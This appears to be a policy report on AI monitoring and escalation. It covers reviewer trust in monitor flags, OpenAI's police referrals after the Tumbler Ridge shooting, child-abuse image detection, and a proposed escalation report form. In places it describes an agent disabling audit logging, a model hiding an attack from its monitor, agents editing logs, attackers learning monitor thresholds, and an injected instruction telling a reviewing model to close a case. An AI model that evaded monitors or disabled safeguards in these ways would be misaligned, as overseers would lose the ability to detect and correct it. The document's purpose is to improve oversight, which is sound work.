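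For a monitor with 5% precision, the combined message might read, "About one in 20 of these flags is real. Open every one, because a check takes two minutes and a missed theft could expose all our customers." The probability prepares the reviewer for about 19 false alarms per real flag, and the instruction keeps them from opening only 5% of the flags to match that probability. If the reviewer has 500 flags and one hour, the message won't help unless the company also reduces the queue or hires more people.

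A single average for the whole monitor can also mislead. Among MagicSchool's recalibrated evaluators, one raised only false flags and two raised only real ones. A reviewer told only that about half of all flags were real would have wasted time on the first evaluator and might have doubted the other two. Separate figures for each kind of incident are more useful, if each is based on enough checked flags.

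Reviewers need a different instruction when the figure is high. If they are told "Reviewers have confirmed 98% of these flags", they may be tempted to approve a flag without reading it, so the company should ask them to identify the evidence before they uphold it. This takes longer, but it gives customers flagged by mistake a real chance of being cleared.

The company also has to calculate the figure in a way that doesn't depend on how many flags reviewers open. Suppose a monitor raises 100 flags a month and 40 are real. Reviewers who know that its precision is 40% open 40 flags at random and confirm 16. If the company counts the 60 unopened flags as false alarms, it will report a precision of 16%. Next month the reviewers open 16 flags and confirm about six, so the reported precision falls to 6%, although the monitor hasn't changed. Calculating precision only from a random sample of flags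 that someone has checked would keep the estimate near 40%.

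## When should a machine's flag about a user go to the police?

Staff at AI companies also decide which flagged users to report to the police. If they dismiss a real threat, people may die, but if they report an empty one, officers may turn up at the home of somebody who was venting or writing fiction. Laws on AI incidents offer little guidance because they mostly cover dangerous models, not dangerous users. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse images, but companies largely set their own threshold for reporting threats of violence.

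### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account to OpenAI's staff. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

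OpenAI's standard for referring a user to the police was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Managers decided that the conversations didn't meet it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five students at the local school, and then herself. She already had a history of contact with police over her mental health, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026).

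O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but did not discover Van Rootselaar's second account until after her name became public.

In June the monitor flagged the right person, and people read the flag in time. A more accurate monitor would not have changed the decision, though better detection might have caught the second account. One drawback of the ban was that it ended the only record OpenAI knew to watch, and a banned user who opens a new account starts with a clean history.

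The word "imminent" made a referral especially hard to justify. Eight months passed between the flag and the killings, so even someone who knew in June what would happen in February might not have called the danger imminent. A credible threat with no date can still be worth reporting, because police have time to look into it.

Police could also have compared the conversations with what they already knew from their mental health contacts with her. Most people with such contacts never attack anyone, so this history would have been weak evidence by itself. But it was independent of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reviewers presumably couldn't see it.

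OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary's letter said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The letter also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, which OpenAI seems to have lacked. Two days after the killings, OpenAI had to ask the provincial government how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026).

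O'Leary says work on the new criteria began "several months" before the letter, and therefore before the killings. When a company loosens its threshold, it can also review the cases it decided not to report under the old one. If OpenAI had done that in time, it might have reported Van Rootselaar before February.

Who made the original decision is in dispute. Survivors and families allege in lawsuits that a safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it. They name Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as the person in charge of the decision. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, says Lehane had no part in the decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of these suits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them, as Weichel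 (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

### From 15 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was referring about 15 to 30 cases a year to police, according to Mint, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Staff from several departments met that summer to settle the criteria for referrals, using about ten cases. Investigators wanted to report far more often. The legal team argued for privacy, and the company worried that unannounced police visits could distress young people and their families.

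In one of the ten cases, OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school for hours. He had uploaded a map of the building and photos of himself with a gun. As far as OpenAI's employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

The outcomes of the Texas teenager's case and Van Rootselaar's are little help in judging how good OpenAI's judgment was. The company turned out to be right about him and wrong about her, but the teenager's conversations sound at least as alarming as what is publicly known of hers.

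On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times as many as before. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement doesn't give the countries involved, the number of arrests, a figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations behind the referrals. The increase could come from looser criteria, better detection, more users, more dangerous users, or fear of another lawsuit.

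If police found a serious plan behind 150 of the 200, OpenAI should probably refer even more people. If they found one behind only five, officers made many needless visits. The published count is consistent with either outcome, and it leaves out the people OpenAI should have reported but didn't.

OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it cites two news stories. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Over nearly two months, he told ChatGPT about wanting to kill his eight-year-old son, attack police officers and then die, according to MDZ's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, a Spanish version of a BBC report. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after they received the case, because they believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th.

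At the farm, police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. Officers thought the rope might point to suicide, and the bottles still needed testing, so neither find confirmed a plan to kill the child. Brenno Andrade, who leads the state's cybercrime police, therefore seems to have overstated the evidence when he said the visit corroborated everything OpenAI had provided. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. Prosecutors had not charged him, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

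This referral may have saved a child's life, or a man may have lost 54 days over something he would never have done. His arrest made it impossible to find out which. Successful prevention often looks just like a false alarm, so for some referrals even complete data on outcomes would not show which it was.

The other story is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It appears to be the case reported in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, in which a man told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He received eight years' probation. A sentence is easier to count than an open investigation, but it doesn't prove that he would have killed her.

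OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to reporting outcomes. The most useful figures would be how many referrals police followed up, how many led to charges or protective action, how many officers judged unfounded, and how many remain unresolved. OpenAI could also count some of the cases it failed to refer. Whenever police name an attacker, it can check whether that person had an account and whether anyone had flagged it, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

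Future counts may also be hard to compare with this one. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. Users whose chats end early will write less that could justify a referral, so the count might fall even if the danger doesn't.

### Known images and guesses about new ones

Companies have much more practice reporting child sexual abuse material. In the United States, they send reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police. Possessing the material is already a crime, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next.

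A monitor can find these images in two ways. One is to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each file and compare it with the hashes of images that people have already examined. OpenAI uses hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a child protection organisation. The other is to run a classifier, which checks for visual signs of abuse and so can flag an image that no one has examined yet.

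A hash match is strong evidence that a file is a copy of a known image. Wrong matches usually happen because somebody put a harmless picture on the list of known images, and everyone who has that picture gets flagged. A classifier has to judge a new image by its appearance, though context can matter a great deal. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos, the company reported him, and police investigated before clearing him.

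OpenAI released a new classifier on 16 November 2026. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool and found about the same number of abusive ones, as Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports. Reviewers who checked its flags on real traffic confirmed 72% as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If both figures apply to the same kind of traffic, they imply roughly this for every 1,000 images that the old tool flagged:

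| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | about 370 | about 370 |
| False flags | about 630 | about 150 |
| Precision | 37% | 72% |

On these assumptions, false flags fell by about three-quarters, and reviewers have far fewer images to check. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports instead that the tool *falsely* flags 48% fewer images. That doesn't fit OpenAI's other figures. With 72% precision, a 48% drop in false flags would make a flagged image only about a quarter more likely to be abusive than before, but OpenAI says it is about twice as likely.

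Neither figure gives the classifier's recall. Two tools that find the same number of abusive images could both be missing half of them.

### Did anyone look at the file?

Before human review, more than one in four of the new classifier's flags are wrong, so OpenAI says people must check them. In the United States, whether police may open a file can also depend on whether someone at the company looked at it first.

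In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system matched four email attachments to known abuse images. Google reported the user to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but nobody at either organization opened the attachments first. An investigator in San Diego then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was an unlawful search.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, police can repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. In Wilson's case, Google had only compared the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of his files with those of known images, whereas the investigator looked at the pictures themselves. Google's staff had once viewed images with the same hashes, but the court did not accept this as a substitute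 for viewing Wilson's files.

Other appeals courts are divided. Decisions in 2018 and 2020 let police open files after a hash match, largely because the match made the contents almost certain. In 2024 another court took the Ninth Circuit's view but let prosecutors use the evidence because police had acted in good faith. The reasoning in the 2018 and 2020 decisions wouldn't easily extend to a classifier, because an officer who opens an image with a 28% chance of being harmless is finding out what it shows.

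The CyberTipline's form has a field for whether the company viewed the entire file. This field is useful because it helps show what the report is based on, and few other reporting forms have an equivalent. An officer who sees "no" or a blank knows that a machine may have made the whole judgment and that opening the file may require a warrant.

Warrants take time, and the CyberTipline received more than 20 million reports in 2024. In February 2026 Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent who investigates online crimes against children in New Mexico, testified in the state's case against Meta that many of the company's tips were "junk". Companies have reason to report too much, since a 2024 federal law widened what they must report and raised the fines for failing to report it.

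A report can also be correct but useless. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it collected to train AI models. NCMEC said it couldn't act on Amazon's reports because they didn't show where the images came from. Even when a hash match identifies a file, investigators may not know whom to look for.

OpenAI has proposed standard fields for CyberTipline reports, including identifiers, likely jurisdiction, a timeline and a mark for imminent harm, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site. These would help with reports like Amazon's. A field for the detection method would also help, because a match to a known image and a classifier score of 0.81 deserve different amounts of trust.

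OpenAI is also giving some investigators AI tools that sort long chat logs and build timelines, with each finding linked to its original source. Investigators need those links to check the findings, because the same company's models may both flag a user and summarise the evidence for the police, and could make the same mistake both times, such as misreading a joke.

### A missed threat or a needless visit

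Eight deaths are a strong argument for reporting more. The harm from a needless police visit is less visible, and it varies greatly with what police do next. In September 2025 a 13-year-old in Florida asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in the middle of class. Gaggle, a system that monitors pupils' activity for schools, flagged the question, and police arrested him. He said it was a joke about a classmate who had been annoying him, according to Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend*.

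Under the earlier formula for when to act, the threshold depends heavily on how police respond. Suppose a mass killing is as bad as 10,000 needless police visits, and a visit would prevent one planned killing in ten. A visit is then worth making if the chance of a real plan is above about 0.1%. If police instead detain the person for weeks, and a needless detention is as bad as 100 needless visits, the threshold rises to about 9%, assuming that detention prevents no more killings than a visit would.

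These numbers are invented, and people will disagree strongly about them. But they show why OpenAI can't choose a sensible threshold without some idea of what the police will do, which it doesn't control. The same message could lead to a quiet conversation in one country and 54 days in custody in another.

A low threshold also produces many referrals. At 0.1%, officers would make about 999 needless visits for each real plan, taking time away from other threats. Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm police. He objects equally to a private threshold because nobody outside the company can tell whether it works.

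Others object to the monitoring itself. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, points out that a conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so it is more like a private message than a social media post. Canada's earlier Online Harms Act, which never passed, exempted private messages and mostly did not require companies to search for harmful content. A duty to report threats would push companies to analyse private conversations. The objection is weaker for OpenAI, which already does this, but a law could force companies that have chosen not to monitor conversations to start.

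People who have violent thoughts may also stop talking about them if they expect a visit from the police. Some would lose a source of help, and the monitor would lose the evidence it depends on. The referral figures can't measure this effect.

Bill C-34, now before Canada's Parliament, would make chatbot companies publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. Officials said in June 2026 that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. OpenAI will therefore probably keep setting its own threshold for reporting Canadian users to the police until at least late 2028.

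A company can also take steps short of calling the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether a violent story is homework or a plan. But parents can be in danger themselves, as Van Rootselaar's mother was, so alerting them can't always replace a referral to the police.

### What the officer needs to be told

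Andrade said the farmer's case was the first AI-generated alert his state had received, and the third in Brazil. OpenAI would be an F on NATO's scale to his officers, meaning they can't yet judge its reliability. They had to decide within days whether to arrest someone, so the contents of the referral mattered more than usual.

OpenAI gave them the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and declined to tell the BBC why. The replies can change what a message means. In the Texas role-play, ChatGPT suggested where the boy should enter the building. An officer who saw only the boy's messages might take "I go in through the gym" as his own plan. Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, argues that investigators need the entire conversation, partly to see whether the chatbot influenced the user.

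Officers also need to know who made each judgment. The lawsuits say OpenAI's system flagged Van Rootselaar for "gun violence activity and attack planning". At that stage, "attack planning" was a category assigned by a machine, which an officer could mistake for a finding. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review a flag in context, and the more serious cases get a deeper investigation before anyone contacts the police. A referral should state what those staff read, what they concluded and whether any of them disagreed. If half the reviewers thought a conversation was fiction, an officer should know that before visiting the user.

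Some details matter more to police than to a company reviewer. Officers need to know how OpenAI connected the account to a particular person, because relatives may share a computer and users may give false names. They should also know whether OpenAI has banned the account, since a ban may have warned the user that someone was reading. Finally, they need to know why the report is urgent. The date in the farmer's case justified moving quickly. If a conversation contains no date, the officer may have time to check first for weapons, earlier incidents or a worried relative, much as American courts expect police to test an anonymous tip before acting on it.

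The officer's reply is just as important for the next case. A one-line reply such as "visited, no weapons, school already aware" would let OpenAI start counting how often its referrals are right, and OpenAI could give that count to the next officer who has never heard of its monitor.

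## What should an AI monitor's escalation report contain?

Published formats for security alerts and AI incidents cover some of what the recipient of a monitor's report needs to know, but none seems to cover all of it. The twelve-field form below is therefore a new proposal, based on those formats and on known failures of monitoring. Nobody has tested it with real reviewers.

### What published formats include

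In March 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a format for AI incident records, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2*. It has eight required fields: the format's version, a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter, a link to supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The link is valuable because it leads to the evidence. But the format has no field for confidence or detection method, and the date is optional. It suits confirmed incidents better than new flags.

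A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, likewise covers incidents "that have occurred", according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

Formats for security alerts and public warnings handle uncertainty better. Tenzir's *Detection Finding* documents an alert format from the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which lets different security products share data. The format requires a severity entry and recommends a separate one for confidence. Confidence means the accuracy of the rule that produced the alert, so it is close to a track record. But the entry is usually only "low", "medium" or "high", so a reader can't tell whether "high" is based on five checked alerts or five thousand.

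Emergency services and automatic sensors use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) to send warnings about floods, fires and other dangers. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* requires separate ratings for urgency, severity and certainty. For certainty, "likely" means a probability above about 50%, and "observed" means that the event has happened or is under way. An AI monitor's report needs a certainty rating for the event and a separate confidence rating for the monitor, like the one OCSF uses for detection rules, because an unreliable monitor will sometimes flag an event that the logs plainly confirm.

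Some researchers have written output formats for language models that act as monitors. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), the model has to support each suspected behaviour with exact quotes and classify it as planned, attempted or successful. The model also gives a confidence score based on how directly the record supports the claim, not on how bad the harm would be. The format in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) has a field for the type of evidence, such as a transcript or a bare description, and flags for mundane errors, jokes and promotional posts. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes a tool that links a finding to the exact message behind it. Meridian Labs also stores the scanner's name, source file and settings with each result.

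The report format in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI security investigators, has no field for expressing doubt. The instructions tell the investigator to focus on evidence "that proves the attack happened". That may work in a benchmark, but most flags from a live monitor may have innocent causes, and a report written to these instructions would have no obvious place to mention them.

### The form and who fills it in

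| Field | What goes in it | Who fills it in | Failure or precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Events, times, exact quotes and pointers to the logs | Monitor; software checks the quotes | OpenAI's alerts name a category but don't describe the event |
| Inferred | Each conclusion, with the observations behind it | Monitor | Anthropic withdrew a claim about what Claude believed |
| Watched system's own account | Anything the system wrote about its actions or motives | Software, by type of message | Mythos 5's reasoning hid its attack from a monitor |
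| Not seen | Unread records, missing logs, systems out of reach | Software, from access settings | Anthropic's July search omitted the transcripts that contained a fourth incident |
| Monitor | Model, version, prompt, threshold, start date | Software | A model upgrade cut one MagicSchool evaluator's pass rate from 97% to 11% |
| Record | Dated counts of checked flags and seeded tests | Software, from the measurement log | A drug dog's handler recorded only the signals that led to arrests |
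| Corroboration | Other sources, and what they share with the monitor | Software and reviewer | Ten agreeing models gave the evidence of about 3.5 independent judges |
| Innocent explanations | The likeliest ones, and a check that would test each | Monitor, then reviewer | Google reported a father for photos taken for a doctor |
| Severity | The harm if the inference is true | Monitor; reviewer can revise it | CVSS 3.1 mixed severity with confidence in one score |
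| Confidence | A separate entry for each claim | Software, then reviewer | CAP separates certainty from severity |
| Human review | Who read what, and any disagreement | Reviewer | CyberTipline reports say whether the company viewed the file |
| Action requested | A check or precaution, with a deadline | Software, from a list that people approved | Brazilian police had a date by which they feared a killing |

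Software can fill in nearly half the fields without a language model's judgment. It can copy the monitor's settings from the system that runs the monitor, separate an agent's tool calls from its written reasoning by message type, and reject any quote that doesn't exactly match text in the transcript.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on compromised AI agents should contain. It warns that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to hide what it did. The "not seen" field should therefore mention any log that the watched agent could have edited.

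That field also has to cover systems the monitor never tried to read. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tested an AI assistant that diagnoses software faults and sends engineers a structured report, which lists every failed attempt to fetch data. In one real incident, the assistant correctly found that a program's image file was unavailable, but it had no access to the company's Amazon cloud account, where a rule had deleted the file. Because the assistant never tried to read the account, the report listed no failed attempt, and the engineers couldn't tell that anything was missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out a similar gap in browser logs, which may not show whether a user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

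The word "verified" is too vague to describe how a report was corroborated. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends stating who or what the validator was, what evidence it used, how separate it was from the system that acted, and how it decided when to stop checking. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sets a good example. A second person inspected all 487 of its records but could see the first person's labels, so the registry doesn't call this an independent check or publish an agreement rate.

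A monitor's list of innocent explanations can do harm if they came from the system being watched. Mythos 5 had written that its target was a simulation, and a monitor could easily repeat that as the most likely innocent explanation. Each explanation therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the system's account, such as looking up who owns the address the system contacted.

The monitor shouldn't invent the requested action either. ARGUS at least partly identified the root cause in all ten test cases, but two of its recommended fixes failed the researchers' standard for usefulness, including one that sent the engineer to the wrong image registry. All six engineers interviewed distrusted the fixes, and one would have trusted the report fully without them. A monitor can choose from a short list of approved actions, such as "read this log" or "pause this agent", and leave repairs to people.

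### Why the record should come from a measurement log

A monitor's statement that it is usually right is weak evidence, because it normally isn't told which of its flags reviewers confirmed. Even its confidence in a single case can be unstable. An early version of ARGUS reported its own confidence, and the score varied between runs of the same scenario. Senja and colleagues replaced the score with a label that software computes from the evidence ARGUS collected.

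The record should instead come from a measurement log with one row for every flag and every seeded test. Each row would contain the date, the monitor's configuration, the type of incident, how the case was chosen for checking, and the outcome. Software can then copy the relevant counts into a report. To calculate the monitor's precision, it should count only flags that were randomly chosen for checking.

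OCSF's list of outcomes is a good starting point for this log. It includes "test", "duplicate" and "insufficient data" as well as true and false positives, so planted and undecided cases need not distort the precision figure. OCSF also has a place to keep the sender's original values when a recipient changes them. If a reviewer lowers a severity rating from "critical" to "medium", the log should keep both ratings so the company can later check whether the monitor rates incidents too severely.

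Someone outside the team that builds the monitor should maintain the log. The builders understand the errors best, but they also have the most reason to classify a borderline flag as a success.

### One incident, reported twice

Suppose an online shop uses AI agents to maintain its databases. At 02:10 on 29 November, the security engineer on duty receives this alert: "HIGH: Agent 14 disabled audit logging to conceal theft of customer data. Confidence 0.93."

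An engineer who believes this alert might cut off the agent and suspend the employee who started its task, while one who has already opened six false alarms that night might leave it until morning. The alert is a poor basis for either decision because it mixes an event with a motive and includes no explanation of what the 0.93 measures.

The completed report comes from the same monitor, which has been in service for nine days.

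| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | 02:04: the agent turned off audit logging on the orders database (tool call 212). 02:05: it began copying customer orders to another server (call 213) |
| Inferred | The agent may be stealing data and hiding the copy |
| Watched system's own account | The agent wrote that logging was slowing down a planned move and that it would turn logging back on |
| Not seen | The company's list of approved changes; who controls the other server; anything before 01:30 |
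| Monitor | Version 1.0, vendor model 5.1, prompt 3, threshold 8 out of 10, in service since 20 November |
| Record | 20–28 November: 41 flags. Reviewers checked 12 at random: 3 real, 8 false, 1 undecided. Caught 18 of 20 seeded cases of disabled logging. Not tested on data theft |
| Corroboration | The database's own log ends at 02:04 with the agent turning logging off. This is independent of the transcript. A second run of the monitor agreed, which is not independent |
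| Innocent explanations | An approved move to a new server. Check the list of changes and ask the employee who started the task |
| Severity | Serious: orders from 340,000 customers |
| Confidence | Logging turned off: confirmed. Copy in progress: transcript only. Theft: no direct evidence |
| Human review | None |
| Action requested | Pause the agent and restore logging before 02:40, when the copy should finish |

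The engineer now has good evidence that the agent turned off a safeguard, but almost none that it stole anything. Three of the monitor's 11 settled flags (27%) were real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 61%. That rate is a rough starting point for this flag, since the 11 covered several kinds of incident.

If mistakenly pausing the agent would cost $500 in delayed work and pausing it in time would prevent a $100,000 loss, then by the earlier formula for when to act, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above 0.5%. Suspending an innocent employee might cost $50,000. Once the agent has stopped, a suspension would prevent much less further loss, perhaps $10,000, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a real theft is above 83%.

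The whole range from 6% to 61% lies between those two thresholds, so nine days of evidence is enough to favour pausing the agent without suspending the employee, though it is too little to show how good the monitor is. With the same thresholds, the alert alone would have led to the wrong decision, because an engineer who took 0.93 for the probability of theft would have had a case for suspending the employee.

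At 02:20 the employee explains that the copy was an approved move to a new server. Nobody had approved turning off the logging. The engineer therefore rejects the claim of theft and confirms the claim that a safeguard was disabled. The measurement log should record the two claims separately, because a single "true" would overstate how well the monitor spotted theft, and a single "false" would understate how well it spotted disabled logging.

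### What an unproven monitor can trigger

A company can turn the same reasoning into a standing rule. This one is also a new proposal:

1. **Check.** A serious flag from an unproven monitor gets a human check within a time limit that depends on its severity.
2. **Precaution.** If the harm could be complete before anyone looks, the flag can pause the action. The pause ends after an hour unless a person renews it.
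3. **Sanction.** The flag alone can't ban a user, discipline an employee or send somebody's name to the police. A named person must first read the original records and find support that doesn't depend on the monitor's judgment or the watched system's explanation of itself.

Another flag doesn't satisfy the third part if it comes from a copy of the monitor or from a different model reading the same transcript. A person who reads a credible threat can still call the police immediately. The rule only prevents the company from calling them just because a new monitor produced a high score.

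The six engineers who tried ARGUS wanted to extend its powers in a similar order. They would first let it run commands from an approved list, then let it make changes that could only restrict access, and have people approve its actions before it carried them out. None proposed full autonomy.

The company should define "unproven" before the monitor starts work, or it will be tempted to drop the label after a lucky week. For example, a monitor could stay unproven for a given type of incident until reviewers have checked 50 randomly chosen flags of that type from its current configuration and confirmed at least 33. With 33 out of 50 confirmed, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for precision is just above 50%.

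Some good monitors will never reach that standard because the incidents they look for are too rare. Their flags can still trigger checks and short pauses. Even in a monitor that does, a third of the flags may be wrong, so promotion should let its flags trigger longer pauses but not automatic sanctions.

Repeated pauses can amount to a sanction. If a monitor mistakenly pauses a customer's agent ten times a week, the customer has effectively lost the service. The company could limit a monitor to three unconfirmed pauses per customer each week, but an attacker could trigger all three pauses and then start the real theft. A person should examine the account as soon as a customer reaches the limit.

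### "It will slow down urgent reports"

Software can fill in most of the form immediately, because it already has the monitor's settings, coverage and record. Human review and the search for corroboration take longer, but a first notice can go out before either is finished.

CAP has a suitable structure for this. An "Alert" can go out first, an "Update" replaces it, and a "Cancel" withdraws it. The later messages identify the one they change. CAP suggests about 160 characters for a headline, which is enough for the invented incident:

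"Agent 14 turned off audit logging at 02:04 and is copying customer orders. No one has checked this yet, and only 3 of the 11 settled flags from this monitor were real. I recommend pausing the agent before 02:40."

The full report could follow within minutes, and a reviewed version within a day. Sidhu and colleagues similarly recommend a shared ID for initial, follow-up and final reports. A cancellation has to reach everyone who saw the first notice, including in a forwarded email or on a dashboard, or the false version will keep circulating.

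Short notices also create a risk that nobody writes the longer report. CAP messages can have an expiry time, but a serious AI flag shouldn't expire unread. If no one responds by the deadline, the system should alert another person.

### "The numbers will look more certain than they are"

An escalation report should give the counts behind the monitor's reliability, such as "three of 11 flags were real", because "27% reliable" doesn't show how few flags the figure is based on. The report must also allow "not tested" as an entry.

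A computed confidence label can mislead as well. ARGUS bases its label on how many of its attempts to fetch data succeeded and how many other kinds of source it found. In the ten test cases, raters judged two of the diagnoses only partly correct. The published rules would have labelled both "Very High", because every fetch had succeeded. Three fully correct diagnoses would have received the lower label "High", because some fetches had failed.

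Ten cases are too few to show that the confidence label is useless, but it measures how completely ARGUS collected its evidence, not whether the diagnosis is right, which some of the engineers wanted to know. One warned that showing a confident label too early could send the team in the wrong direction. Several proposed that gaps in the evidence could lower the label but nothing could raise it above what the evidence supports. A monitor's report can avoid some of this confusion by giving a reason for each confidence entry, such as "confirmed by the database's log".

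### "Reviewers will drown in detail"

This objection has the best evidence. Four of the six engineers found ARGUS's report too dense to use under pressure, even though it had a fixed order and clear headings. They asked for a one- or two-sentence summary that they could read in ten seconds. One engineer had been scrolling past the opening sections to find the summary, then going back to the top.

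The first notice can serve as that summary at the top of the full report. Below it, the reviewer needs the observations, the innocent explanations and the requested action. The report can hide the monitor's settings and complete test results until someone opens them, as ARGUS does with its list of evidence. But any gap in the monitor's information that could change the decision belongs near the top. In the invented case, the monitor's lack of access to the list of approved changes matters more than its prompt number.

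A team that receives 10,000 reports a week would need more than 800 hours to read them at five minutes each, however well they are laid out. The company therefore has to merge duplicates and filter the flags before it produces full reports. Filtering can hide serious incidents, as when Anthropic's second-stage filter kept two accidental mass deletions from reaching reviewers. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that people be able to audit the filtering rules, and that these rules never hide alerts in high-severity categories.

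### "It will expose private data"

A full transcript may contain medical details, passwords or the words of people who have nothing to do with the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the evidence a company keeps and the part it discloses in a report. They also describe an unusual risk, in which an attacker causes an incident just so that the mandatory report will reveal the company's secrets.

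Pointers to the logs reduce the problem because an engineer with permission can open the original, while someone who receives a forwarded copy sees only the reference. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends different views for different readers. A developer might see the detailed run, while an affected person would see only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy.

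A police officer who can't open the company's logs will get little use from pointers to them. A report to that officer should include both sides of the relevant conversation and state what the company has removed.

For public reports, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing narrative text with broad categories. This protects privacy but removes most of the observations, so outsiders can count incidents but not check them. A rare enough combination of categories can still identify a company, so a public report might give only the number of flags of each broad type that reviewers confirmed.

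### "It will teach others how to avoid the monitor"

Pustozerova and colleagues take this danger seriously because an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that never appears in a report. The threshold, the prompt and the list of unread traffic would help such an attacker most. An AI agent with access to the company's internal chat might also find them there.

The company can give these details to the few people who investigate flags and keep the reports where agents can't read them. An outside recipient could get the monitor's start date, its record and a configuration number, which a regulator or court-appointed expert could later use to find the full settings. Other outsiders would have to trust the company's description of what it had tested, which is a real loss, but they would still know that the monitor had been running for nine days and that reviewers had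 confirmed three of its 11 settled flags.

Attackers can also target the report itself. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that if AI agents file or analyse reports, someone may exploit those agents to reveal or insert information. A quote from a suspicious email could contain an instruction for the next model to mark the case as harmless. The software should label quotes as untrusted text, and no model that reads them should be able to close a serious case without a person's approval.
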